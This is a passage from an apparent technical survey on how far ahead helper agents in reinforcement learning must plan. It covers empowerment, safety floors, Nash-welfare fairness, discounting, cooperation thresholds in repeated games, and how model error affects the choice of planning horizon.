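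In *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment", 2020), Du and colleagues gave a helper the objective of increasing a person's empowerment. The helper clears the way so that the person can reach a destination alone, rather than carrying them there. It could not outperform a helper that knew the person's goal, so the method is mainly useful when the goal is hard to infer.

Calculating another agent's empowerment requires a simulator of the environment and knowledge of that agent's possible actions. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) proposes three measures of "choice" that a helper can estimate by watching the agent it helps, called the leader. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach n steps from now. Entropic choice also depends on how likely the leader is to reach each state. If four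 states are equally likely, entropic choice is 2 bits. If the leader reaches one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it is only about 0.24 bits, although discrete choice is still 4. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

The two entropy measures depend on what the leader tends to do as well as what it could do. A person who knows exactly where she is going therefore scores low, and a helper might raise her score by making her hesitate.

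Franzmeyer and colleagues justify the approach with a theoretical result by Turner and colleagues, who showed that under certain symmetry conditions, most reward functions favour actions that keep more future states available. Because the result covers most reward functions but not all, it does not guarantee that more options will help a particular person.

Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper maximises the discounted sum of the leader's choice over time, so two settings determine how far ahead it looks. At any moment, it counts the options the leader has within n steps, and the discount factor γ sets how much the leader's options at later moments matter. The researchers tested n = 1, 3 and 12 with γ = 0.1 and 0.7 in two small grids, where 12 steps is effectively unlimited.

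In the first grid, the leader can reach an apple only while the helper stands on a switch that holds a door open. With larger values of n and γ, the helper went to the switch and stayed there. With smaller values, it did nothing useful, and the leader failed.

In the second grid, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a dead-end hallway, so the leader needs no help. With a high γ, the helper stayed out of the way when n was large, but when n was small it blocked the hallway entrance and kept the leader from the apple. The leader has few places to step to inside a hallway, so a helper that counts options only a step or so ahead gives the hallway a low score, and a high γ gives it a reason to keep the leader out permanently. Counting further ahead removes the problem because the helper then takes into account the part of the grid that the leader can't reach when the entrance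 is blocked.

A longer horizon did not help every method. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran AvE with every n from 1 to 12. It opened the door only for n = 2 to 5 and avoided blocking the hallway only for n = 1 and 2, so it succeeded in both grids only at n = 2. They suspect that AvE's practical estimate mixes the helper's own options with the leader's.

In a third task, the planning horizon made no clear difference. At every step, a helper received one unit of each of three resources and divided them between two consumers, who each wanted only two of the three. Under random allocation, about 34% of attempts to consume failed. Helpers that maximised choice reduced this to 7–8%, whether they counted options one step ahead or three, and a helper that knew the consumers' rewards also had a failure rate of about 8%. Each delivery affected the consumers' options almost at once, so counting further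 ahead added little.

The approach also worked in two larger games. In a foraging game that required two agents to collect each apple, a helper trained on the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, helpers trained on choice protected the leader better than helpers trained on its reward, possibly because choice changes at every step while captures are rare. In both games, however, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the leader's choice directly from its policy, which a helper outside a simulation could not do.

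Preserving a person's options can fail to improve their welfare, even over a long horizon. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that maximising empowerment can conflict with a person's goal when pursuing that goal limits their ability to pursue others. For example, a helper that maximises empowerment would hinder someone who wants to enter a monastery or raise four children, because that person wants a life with fewer options. A person in constant pain can also have as many reachable states as a healthy person. Empowerment does account for death, because an agent in a terminal state has none, as Christov-Moore and colleagues point out. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* shows that maximising one user's empowerment can reduce a bystander's.

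A designer who knows a little about the partner can list specific abilities to protect instead of counting every reachable state. Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a mail room where an agent could leave the key in one of three places. Two of five later users could enter the first place, four could enter the second, and all five could enter the third, which was the farthest away. The agent earned α₂ times the share of users who could still collect a parcel, and lost a point for each step. It left the key in the first place with α₂ = 1, the second with α₂ = 5, and the third with α₂ = 25. Raising α₂ from 5 to 25 increased the value of the last user's access to the agent from 1 point to 5.

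### Keeping the partner above a floor

A designer can make the bottom of the safe range a floor that the partner's condition must not fall below, instead of adding the partner's welfare to a sum. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-state model to show how much this can change the decision. The model has a single decision-maker, and the paper's examples are the climate, fisheries and farmland, but the model also fits a physiotherapist planning a patient's recovery.

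The patient is either fit to exercise or injured. While the patient is fit, an intensive programme brings 1 unit of progress a day but causes an injury with probability δ, and a gentle programme brings 0.5 with no risk. An injured patient makes no progress and recovers with probability ρ per day, but only on the gentle programme. The risky policy uses the intensive programme whenever the patient is fit, and the cautious policy never uses it.

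Barfuss and colleagues judge such policies in three ways:

- A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted return from any state.
- It is sustainable if every state that it eventually visits has a value of at least some chosen minimum.
- It is safe if every state that it eventually visits belongs to a chosen set, which here contains only "fit".

They scale the values so that they are comparable with a single day's reward. The risky policy is then worth the following in each state:

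fit: (1 − δ)(1 − (1 − ρ)γ) / (1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ)

injured: (1 − δ)ργ / (1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ)

The cautious policy is worth 0.5 when the patient is fit. With δ = 0.1, ρ = 0.2 and a minimum acceptable value of 0.3, the risky policy comes out as follows:

| γ | Value when fit | Value when injured | Optimal | Sustainable | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
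| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes | No |

The risky policy is optimal in every row, although it leaves the patient injured a third of the time in the long run. Even a planner that doesn't discount the future prefers it, because 0.60 is more than 0.5. But foresight changes the decision when injuries are more likely. With δ = 0.3, the risky policy is worth 0.56 at γ = 0.5 but only 0.36 at γ = 0.9, so the more patient planner switches to the gentle programme.

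The "sustainable" column shows that a floor on discounted returns can fail to protect the patient. The policy is unsustainable at γ = 0.5 and sustainable at γ = 0.9, but the patient's injuries are the same in both cases. A planner with a higher γ gives more weight to the later recovery, which raises the value of being injured above the minimum. To protect the patient, a floor has to apply to the patient's condition, as it does in the safety test.

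Barfuss and colleagues found that all eight combinations of results from the three tests can occur. When they varied every parameter from 0 to 1, the three tests agreed in about 45% of cases. In the most common disagreement, a risky policy was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. Their rough estimates place farmland in this group, since soil takes about a century to degrade and perhaps three centuries to recover.

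One remedy they suggest is constrained optimisation, in which the agent looks for the best policy among those that respect the floor. In the example, the physiotherapist would choose the gentle programme, giving up 0.1 units of progress a day on average to avoid all further injuries. A floor can be impossible to meet. If the patient needed 0.7 units a day, neither programme would be enough, and the designer would have to say which requirement the agent should relax first.

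Because of the word "eventually", the cautious policy also counts as safe even for a patient who is injured at the start and takes years to recover. To protect a partner's wellbeing, the designer would need to constrain both how long recovery takes and where it ends.

### Sharing between several recipients

With several recipients, the agent needs a social welfare function to combine their returns into one number. The sum ignores how welfare is distributed, and the minimum counts only the worst-off recipient. The product, known as Nash welfare, rises when anyone gains, and a gain of a given size raises it by a larger proportion when it goes to someone who has less. Many authors take the nth root of the product for n recipients, which ranks outcomes the same way when they are certain.

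| Returns of two recipients | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 and 9 | 13 | 4 | 36 |

The last two rows show a weakness of the minimum, which does not change when the second recipient gains 5 units at nobody's expense. In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) set out four conditions for a fair measure. One is that it must reward such gains, and another is that only the ratios between each recipient's returns may affect the ranking of policies. They prove that only the product, and measures that rank policies the same way, meet all four conditions.

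Because only ratios matter, changing the units of one recipient's welfare does not affect the agent's choice, which removes the main difficulty with weighted sums. But the product needs returns that are never negative, so it cannot use drives directly as penalties. If one recipient is beyond help, the product is also 0 for every plan, so it cannot guide the agent's choices about the others.

The order of help matters too. Suppose an agent has one meal to give each day for two days, to either Ana or Ben. The sum of their meal counts is 2 however it distributes the meals. If the agent gives the second meal to whoever missed the first, the product of the counts is 1. If it always feeds Ana, the product is 0. If it flips a coin each day, the product is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so its average is 0.5.

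An agent whose only information is who is there to be fed cannot do better than flipping a coin. If it feeds Ana with probability p each day, the chance that both people eat over two days is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. To do better, it has to remember who ate yesterday, but it doesn't have to plan beyond the current meal.

Foresight becomes necessary if the agent can reach Ben only on the first day. Whoever eats first, the product is still 0 that evening, so an agent that looks one day ahead has no reason to prefer Ben. If it breaks the tie at random, it gets an average of 0.5. An agent that looks two days ahead feeds Ben first. The table gives the average product for each combination of abilities:

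| Agent | Both reachable on both days | Ben reachable on day 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, looks 1 day ahead | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory, looks 1 day ahead | 1 | 0.5 |
| No memory, looks 2 days ahead | 0.5 | 1 |
| Memory, looks 2 days ahead | 1 | 1 |

In the second column, foresight is enough because the agent can tell which day it is from whether Ben is present. When chance affects who has already received something, the agent also needs to remember who received it, even if its forecasts are perfect. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one of n users, chosen at random, receives a unit. The agent then chooses one user to leave out, and all the others receive a unit. A policy that remembers who received the first unit can leave that user out and achieve a Nash welfare of 1, while a policy without memory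 averages at most 1/n.

The coin flip also shows why the designer has to specify whether to average before or after calculating welfare. Ana and Ben get one meal each on average, and the product of those averages is 1, as good as the careful policy, but the average of the products is only 0.5. Fan and colleagues maximise the average of the welfare scores, so that a policy under which somebody loses out in every run does not count as fair. Mandal and Gan instead apply the welfare measure to average returns, which is reasonable if the same people will take part in many runs and their luck evens out.

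This choice also affects how hard the problem is. If the agent has a full model of the environment, it can efficiently maximise the Nash welfare of average returns with linear programming. By contrast, Fan and colleagues prove that maximising average Nash welfare is APX-hard, which means that unless P = NP, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best policy in every case. The proof treats dividing up indivisible items as a sequence of decisions, one item per step. Such problems are hard even when nothing happens by chance.

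Their own algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, therefore aims for good policies rather than optimal ones. For each action, it stores a list of expected future returns, one per recipient. It adds these to what each recipient has already received, then picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare. If Ana ate yesterday, feeding her again gives totals of 2 and 0, while feeding Ben gives 1 and 1, so it feeds Ben.

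Fan and colleagues prove that the stored values converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal. In a simulated taxi service with several routes, their algorithm had the highest Nash welfare of the methods they compared and the second-highest total. The best weighted sum had the highest total because it neglected the harder routes, but it had the lowest Nash welfare. The algorithm learned more slowly as the number of recipients grew.

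### How much of the past to remember

A record of everything that each recipient has ever received keeps growing, which makes learning harder. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, let old allocations fade instead. Each recipient's record Z is updated at every step by the formula

Zₜ = γₚZₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where uₜ is what the recipient gets now and γₚ is a discount factor for the past. With γₚ = 0 the agent remembers nothing, and with γₚ = 1 it remembers everything. For any value below 1, the record can never exceed the largest possible u divided by 1 − γₚ, however long the process lasts. An allocation loses half its weight after about 7 steps when γₚ is 0.9, and after about 69 steps when it is 0.99.

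Fading also changes what counts as fair. Suppose Alice receives one meal a day for ten days before Bob arrives, and the agent then feeds whoever has the lower record. With perfect memory, Bob gets the next ten meals. With γₚ = 0.9, Alice's record is only about 6.5 when Bob arrives and continues to fade, so Bob gets five meals in a row before Alice eats again. Kumar and Yeoh argue that full compensation can be unfair to someone like Alice, who took nothing from Bob. But the same fading would also halve Bob's compensation if he had been there all along and the agent had ignored him.

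In their experiment, a learning agent gave two resources per step to ten recipients, two of whom always benefited a lot from them. With perfect memory, the agent learned to share fairly in episodes of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps, it did no better than an agent without memory, while agents with fading memory still learned fair policies. A γₚ of 0.9 was enough when the objective was the product, but the minimum required 0.99, probably because the minimum changes only when the worst-off recipient's record changes.

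Every agent trained for a million steps, which allowed only 100 episodes of the longest length. The results show that perfect memory made this learning problem harder, not that it leads to worse decisions. An agent that gives each meal to whoever has received the least needs no training, and a long record doesn't make its decisions worse.

Forgetting an allocation is also less dangerous when the agent tracks the recipient's condition separately. If last year's hunger left Bob malnourished, the agent can still see that he is malnourished after the record of his missed meals has faded. It forgets only Bob's claim to compensation and still has a reason to feed him.

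## Working out how far ahead the agent must look

An agent whose objective counts its partner's later welfare still needs a planning horizon, and the right length depends on the problem. A meal helps a hungry partner at once, but a newly planted orchard takes years to produce food. If the partner only receives help, the designer can often find the necessary horizon by counting the steps between an action and its benefit. If the partner responds, the designer also has to work out how patient each party must be for cooperation to be worthwhile. Both calculations give a minimum horizon, and the computation required and errors in the agent's forecasts limit how far beyond it the agent should look.

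### Counting the steps until help arrives

In the food-sharing environment of Yoshida and Man, passing food helps the Partner at the next step. A Low agent's drive is 2.94 higher than a High agent's. Suppose the Possessor is High, observes that the Partner is Low, has a welfare weight w of 0.5 and looks only one step ahead. Passing food lowers the Partner's drive by 2.94, a gain of 1.47 at that weight. It also gives the Possessor a 0.1 chance of becoming Low itself, an expected loss of 0.29. The gain is larger than the loss, so the Possessor passes the food.

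Yoshida and Man did not test a one-step agent, but their published settings are enough to calculate all its choices. The table gives the expected fall in the combined drive after one step:

| Possessor, Partner | Eat | Pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, High | −0.15 | −0.29 | Eat |
| High, Low | 0 | 1.18 | Pass |
| Low, High | 2.80 | 0 | Eat |
| Low, Low | 2.94 | 1.47 | Eat |

An agent that follows this table never leaves itself or the Partner Low for more than two steps in a row. Since an episode ends early only after ten such steps, the one-step agent would keep both alive for the full 2,000 steps. Looking further ahead would not change any of the four choices.

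Foresight does matter in this environment if the Possessor cares less about the Partner. A one-step agent passes food only if w is above 0.1. A more patient agent also counts the later steps at which the fed Partner is still High. Its own risk lasts only one step, because it can eat straight afterwards. It therefore passes food whenever w is above 0.1 × (1 − 0.9γ), which for γ = 0.99 is about 0.011, or roughly a ninth of the one-step agent's threshold.

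The grid environment requires a longer horizon because the food and the Partner are at opposite ends of its five positions. An agent at the food has to pick up a portion, move left four times and pass it, so the Partner first benefits at the sixth action. An agent next to the Partner has to walk to the food first, so the benefit comes at the tenth action. An agent at the food with a horizon of five steps or fewer has no reason to pick up a portion for the Partner, however large w is.

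The agent's own appetite can partly make up for a short horizon. With a horizon of six to nine steps, an agent next to the Partner has no reason to fetch more food for it, but it eventually gets hungry and returns to the food, and from there the Partner is within its horizon. With a horizon of five, an agent that had picked up a portion for itself might carry it to the Partner instead. Its next meal would then be six actions away, beyond its horizon, so it would have no reason to walk back.

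A neglected Partner that starts at its set point takes about 333 steps to die, but the agent doesn't need to look that far ahead. The drive rises long before death and falls as soon as a hungry Partner eats, so an agent that looks six or ten steps ahead already has reason to make the trip. If the objective counted only survival, an agent with a ten-step horizon would have no reason to set out until the Partner was about ten steps from death. It might keep the Partner alive, but always close to starvation, and one wasted step could be fatal. A measure of wellbeing that changes well before death therefore partly substitutes for a longer horizon.

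In general, the horizon must cover the delay between an action and its benefit, or the agent must have an estimate of the value of what lies beyond the horizon. Suppose a delivery in the grid is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The situation just before each action then has the following value:

| Next action | Value |
|---|---|
| Pick up food | 0.59 |
| First move left | 0.66 |
| Second move left | 0.73 |
| Third move left | 0.81 |
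| Fourth move left | 0.90 |
| Pass | 1.00 |

With these values stored, an agent can deliver the food by looking only one step ahead, because each correct action leads to a situation with a higher value. The learning algorithm in Yoshida and Man's experiments trains an estimate of such values together with the policy. But the estimate must come either from experience of complete deliveries or from an earlier calculation that looked far enough ahead.

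Even with a long enough horizon, the agent can fail if it makes a new plan after every action. If the agent is at the food with a horizon of seven steps and no discounting, and its reward is the fall in drive, delivering at the sixth action gives the same total as delivering at the seventh, so the agent may wait for a step. It then faces the same choice again and can go on waiting until the Partner dies. Discounting breaks the tie, as does a penalty equal to the drive at every step.

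### When looking further stops changing the decision

People who schedule batteries also have to work out how far ahead to look, because they must decide whether to charge now without knowing every later electricity price. *How long is long enough?* (2024) defines a "forecast horizon" as a planning horizon long enough that the best near-term decision stays the best whatever prices follow, so looking further ahead would not improve it.

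This is a demanding test for a helper. An agent choosing between a hot meal and a stove repair already prefers the repair, by 1.2 to 1, when it counts three steps without discounting. But three steps are a forecast horizon only if the later effects are harmless, which they would not be if the repaired stove could burn the house down in step five.

Discounting limits how much the steps left out of the plan can matter. Suppose one plan is ahead by 1 unit after H steps, and they can differ by at most 1 unit at each later step. The later steps cannot reverse the decision once γᴴ/(1 − γ) is below 1. With γ = 0.9, this takes 22 steps, although the effective horizon is only 10. Without discounting, there is no such limit, so the designer needs specific knowledge about the partner to rule out a late reversal.

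*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design* (2026) uses a weaker and more practical test. Its "effective planning horizon" is the length beyond which more information about the future adds no profit, assuming perfect forecasts. This length depends on the problem, unlike the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which depends only on the agent's discount factor. If welfare replaces profit in this test, food sharing with w = 0.5 has an effective planning horizon of one step.

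### How patient an agent must be to cooperate

A partner who responds can give an agent a selfish reason to help, but only if the agent gives enough weight to the response. The simplest case is grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, an agent facing grim trigger gets one of these totals:

- cooperating forever: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)
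- defecting forever: 5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Cooperation is at least as good when

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount the agent loses in each later round.

A milder punishment requires more patience. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compares grim trigger with tit-for-tat, which retaliates for only one round after a single defection. An agent can exploit this by alternating, defecting in one round and accepting the sucker's payoff in the next. The discounted totals against tit-for-tat are:

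| γ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.95 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 9.00 | 13.89 |

The first two columns of totals are the same against grim trigger. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating is best only when γ is at least (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. At γ = 0.6, the same selfish agent would cooperate with a grim-trigger partner but defect every second round against a tit-for-tat partner, which is more forgiving.

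Garrido-Merchán argues that a researcher who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has measured the game's threshold rather than a property of the learning algorithm.

A fixed planning horizon can have a similar effect to patience. An undiscounted agent that plans two steps ahead against grim trigger gets 8 points by cooperating and then defecting, and 6 by defecting twice, so it cooperates now and plans to defect in the next round. If it replans after every round, the planned defection is always one round away and never happens. If the game ends, the agent defects in the last round.

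Enough patience makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. In 1986, Fudenberg and Maskin proved the folk theorem for discounted games: roughly, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1 point per round. Garrido-Merchán calculates that one player could receive about 4.3 points per round while the other gets 1.01. Both players would be far-sighted, and neither could gain by changing its strategy, but one would be barely better off than under permanent mutual defection.

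### Agents that learn to cooperate

These thresholds show when cooperation is worth maintaining. Geng and colleagues asked when agents that learn from their own rewards will keep cooperating. Their agents use Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each situation. An agent usually picks the action with the highest value, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking at random. A strategy is stable if learning returns to it after a small disturbance to the stored values.

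They mainly use the donation game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b.

Patience matters to these agents only if today's action affects later rewards, which can happen through the partner's memory, the agent's reputation or the state of the environment. In the environmental case, cooperation brings a benefit b_A in a productive state A and a smaller benefit b_B in a degraded state B. If both agents cooperate, the next state is A. Any defection makes it B. The table gives the conditions for stable cooperation when exploration is rare, with the thresholds for the payoffs that Geng and colleagues simulated (b = 5, b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1):

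| What links today to later | Strategy | Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the last round | Grim trigger | γ > c/b | 0.20 |
| Memory of the last round | Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | 0.25 |
| Reputation, observed with probability q = 0.9 | Cooperate with partners in good standing | γ > c/(bq) | 0.22 |
| State of the environment | Cooperate in state A only | γ > c/b_A | 0.20 |
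| State of the environment | Always cooperate | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) | 0.33 |

Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects if they made different choices. Unlike grim trigger, it can therefore return to cooperation after a mistake.

The last condition follows from considering a single defection against a partner that always cooperates. Defecting saves the agent c now but puts both agents in state B for the next step, where the agent receives b_B instead of b_A. This loss of b_A − b_B is weighted by γ because it comes one step later. If the agent then resumes cooperating, the environment recovers after that step, so cooperating is better than defecting when γ(b_A − b_B) exceeds c.

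Tit-for-tat is missing from the table because it never passes this stability test, which requires every action to be the best one in every situation, including those that arise only by mistake. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other. A patient player would do better to forgive, and an impatient one to always defect.

Too much patience can also destabilise grim trigger. Once cooperation has broken down, a very patient agent finds it worthwhile to cooperate at a loss, because its partner might happen to explore cooperation in the same round and restore mutual cooperation. For b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, grim trigger is stable only for γ between about 0.20 and 0.985, according to Geng and colleagues' formula.

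The agents in their simulations initially preferred defection. In the repeated game, they moved to win-stay, lose-shift. In the two-state environment, they consistently learned to cooperate in both states. The main simulations all used γ = 0.999, an effective horizon of 1,000 steps. They therefore show that very patient agents can learn to cooperate, but not whether cooperation appears just above the calculated thresholds.

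When exploration is rare, mutual defection remains stable at every γ in both the repeated game and the two-state environment. The simulated agents escaped it because random variation in their experience sometimes shifted their stored values far enough. Raising γ above a threshold makes cooperation stable, but a designer may still have to start the agents off cooperating.

In larger groups, cooperation can be impossible at any discount factor γ. In a two-state game for k players, each contribution is multiplied by r_A or r_B, depending on the state, and then shared equally among all players. Each defector adds to the risk of degradation. Geng and colleagues find that cooperation in both states requires k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B). With their values of r_A = 2.8 and r_B = 1.2, a group of four needs γ above 0.75. A group of five would need γ above 1.375, but γ cannot exceed 1.

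### Exchanging patience for concern

Geng and colleagues' agents count only their own rewards. Repeating the comparison for agents with a welfare weight w shows how much less patience an agent needs when it cares about its partner. The result below extends their condition and does not appear in their paper.

Suppose both agents have the same w and are in state B. Cooperating now costs an agent c and gives its partner b_B, which the agent values at w·b_B. It also means that both agents are in state A at the next step, where each receives b_A instead of b_B. The agent values that improvement at (1 + w)(b_A − b_B), so it cooperates when

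w·b_B − c + γ(1 + w)(b_A − b_B) > 0

or equivalently

γ > (c − w·b_B)/((1 + w)(b_A − b_B))

In state A, b_A replaces b_B in the numerator. That condition is easier to meet because b_A is larger, so state B determines whether the agents always cooperate. With c = 1, b_A = 3.5 and b_B = 1.5, the thresholds are:

| w | γ needed in state A | γ needed in state B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
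| 0.5 | none | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | none | none |

A modest concern for the partner (w = 0.2) reduces the effective horizon needed for cooperation from 2 steps to about 1.4.

The two columns also show how considerate but myopic agents can get stuck in the less productive state. With w = 0.5 and γ = 0, both agents cooperate in state A, because giving the partner 3.5 is worth 1.75 to the giver, who gives up only 1. If an accident takes them to state B, giving is worth only 0.75, so both stop cooperating and never repair the environment. A researcher who watched them only in state A could not tell that they lacked foresight. They would recover if they gave even slight weight to the next step, with γ above 0.08.

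Each agent has to meet its own condition. If one agent is too impatient and defects, the environment degrades however patient and considerate the other is. In state B, the considerate agent may continue to give if w is above c/b_B (0.67 here), but it cannot restore state A alone.

### When the loss is distant

In the two-state game, the environment degrades immediately after a defection. Climate change and the exhaustion of a fishery take longer, and recovery may take longer still. In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), Barfuss, Donges and colleagues study this case with a public goods game in which a lack of cooperation can push the environment into collapse. They vary how long collapse and recovery take, how much damage collapse does, how many actors there are and how much the actors care about the future.

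They distinguish three kinds of game. In a tragedy of the commons, each actor does better by defecting. In a coordination game, an actor does better by cooperating if enough others cooperate. In a "comedy" of the commons, cooperation is the better choice whatever the others do. If collapse is distant and severe enough, greater concern for the future can turn a tragedy into a coordination game and then into a comedy. Patience matters most when the damage is slow to arrive, because even short-sighted actors would have some reason to avoid an immediate collapse.

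Barfuss and colleagues also find that strong concern for the future does not always make actors cooperate. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), a summary from the institute where Donges works, explains that cooperation ultimately depends on how severe actors perceive the threat to be. A patient actor gives full weight to the damage from collapse, but still won't cooperate if that damage is smaller than what the actor would lose by preventing collapse.

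The two-state donation game has the same limit. If b_A is 3.5, b_B is 2.8 and c is 1, a selfish agent loses 1 now by cooperating and 0.7 at the next step if the state degrades. The threshold for γ is 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43, so the agent defects at every possible γ. With a welfare weight of 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.52 and cooperation becomes possible. When the agent's own share of the later loss is too small to justify action, a longer horizon doesn't help, and the designer has to include the other agents' losses in the objective.

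The number of actors matters because each one weighs what it gives up by cooperating against its own share of the damage. For large groups, Barfuss and colleagues find that the damage needed to change the type of game approaches a fixed amount per actor. Doubling the number of actors therefore roughly doubles the total damage needed to make cooperation attractive. The amount per actor doesn't depend on how productive the public good is, even though theorists usually regard productivity as the source of the dilemma.

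### Why a longer horizon can make decisions worse

Once the horizon covers the relevant delays, extending it further has drawbacks, the most obvious being computing time. The agent in the grid chooses among five actions at each step, so there are 15,625 possible sequences over six steps and about 9.8 million over ten. A planner can avoid most of this work by storing results for situations that it reaches by several routes. This is easy in a small grid but harder with a description of a real person's health and circumstances, which has far more possible states.

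Planners for larger problems usually check a sample of action sequences instead of all of them. *HaM-World* (2026) tests a planner of this kind, which uses a learned model to predict the results of its actions. The experiment kept the trained models fixed and varied only the planning horizon in four control tasks, none of which had a partner to care for. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps in every task. Compared with the usual horizon of 6, a horizon of 20 improved performance only in the task of balancing a pole on a cart. In the other three tasks, performance fell by 8.8% to 85.8%, while planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation.

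Planning extra steps ahead can do harm because a learned model makes mistakes, and each prediction starts from the one before. Small errors also add up when an effect lasts many steps. Suppose an agent can either give its partner 1 unit of welfare now or start an exercise programme that brings x units at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, the programme is worth γx/(1 − γ). If x is really 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the programme is worth only 0.45, so the immediate help is better. But if the agent has seen only a few unusually successful patients, it may estimate x at 0.15, value the programme at 1.35 and wrongly choose it.

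If the agent plans with γ = 0.8 instead, its mistaken estimate gives the programme a value of only 0.6, and it chooses correctly. The smaller discount factor reduces the effect of the error without correcting the estimate. But it would do harm if x really were 0.15, because the agent would reject a programme that the evaluator values at 1.35. Whether a shorter horizon helps depends on how much the agent can trust its information about later effects.

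Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analyse this trade-off for an agent that estimates a model from data and then plans as if the model were correct. They evaluate the resulting policy in the true environment with a fixed discount factor, γ_eval, and ask which discount factor, γ, the agent should plan with.

Their explanation is that a longer horizon gives the agent more policies to choose from. With γ = 0, only immediate rewards matter, so if the rewards are known and there are no ties, only one policy can be best. As γ rises, the best policy depends more on where actions lead. A problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 policies, and at a high enough γ, at least 256 of them could be best under some transition rule. An agent with little data may pick a policy that fits chance patterns in its sample, just as a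 statistical model with too many parameters can fit noise.

Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on the loss that has one term for each side of the trade-off. Let R be the largest possible reward, n the number of observations of each action in each state, and N the number of policies that could be best at the chosen γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(γ_eval − γ)R/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) · √(ln(2·S·A·N/δ)/(2n))

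where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the price of ignoring later results, and it falls to 0 as γ approaches γ_eval. The second term is the price of relying on an imperfect model. It increases with γ and decreases as the agent collects more data.

The formula shows the direction of the two effects but is too loose to use for choosing a value of γ. With ten states, two actions, 50 observations of each action in each state, γ_eval = 0.99, γ = 0.9, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, its upper bound on the loss is more than 140, although the largest possible loss is 100.

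The experiments give more direct evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and judged policies using a discount factor of γ_eval = 0.99. They estimated models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 records of ten random actions each. The best discount factor for planning could be smaller than 0.99, and it tended to rise with the amount of data. An agent that has just met its partner may therefore do better to start with a short horizon and lengthen it as it gathers experience.

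In many problems of care, harm tends to appear late, but the random problems have no special tendency of this kind. A drug, for example, may relieve pain for a month and damage the liver over several years. An agent with a short horizon leaves out the later damage every time, so it consistently underestimates the drug's harm. Good average results on random problems therefore do not show that a short horizon is safe for a patient taking such a drug.

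Even when the model is accurate, the loss from planning too few steps ahead depends on the problem. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) identifies properties of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss. For example, a short horizon does little damage if every state the agent can bring about is about equally good for the partner from then on. Irreversible injuries make some later states much worse than others, so the agent needs to look further ahead when they are possible.

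The agent can use different planning horizons in different states. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that estimates how much error a model accumulates around each state and shortens the horizon where the error is large. In the reported experiments, agents learned more efficiently with this method than with the methods it was compared with. A helper could likewise plan far ahead for a partner's ordinary days and only a short way in unfamiliar conditions. But a rare illness is both unfamiliar and likely to have lasting effects, so the method would shorten the horizon when the partner most needs the helper to plan far ahead.

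If a benefit arrives later than the agent can reliably forecast, the designer can sometimes reduce the number of steps by defining larger actions. In the grid, a single action called "fetch food and deliver it" would bring the benefit within a one-step horizon. The model would then have to predict only the result of the whole trip, which it could learn from past deliveries. But the agent could not change its plan on the way, even if the Partner's condition changed.

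## Planning ahead with a model of how the partner will respond

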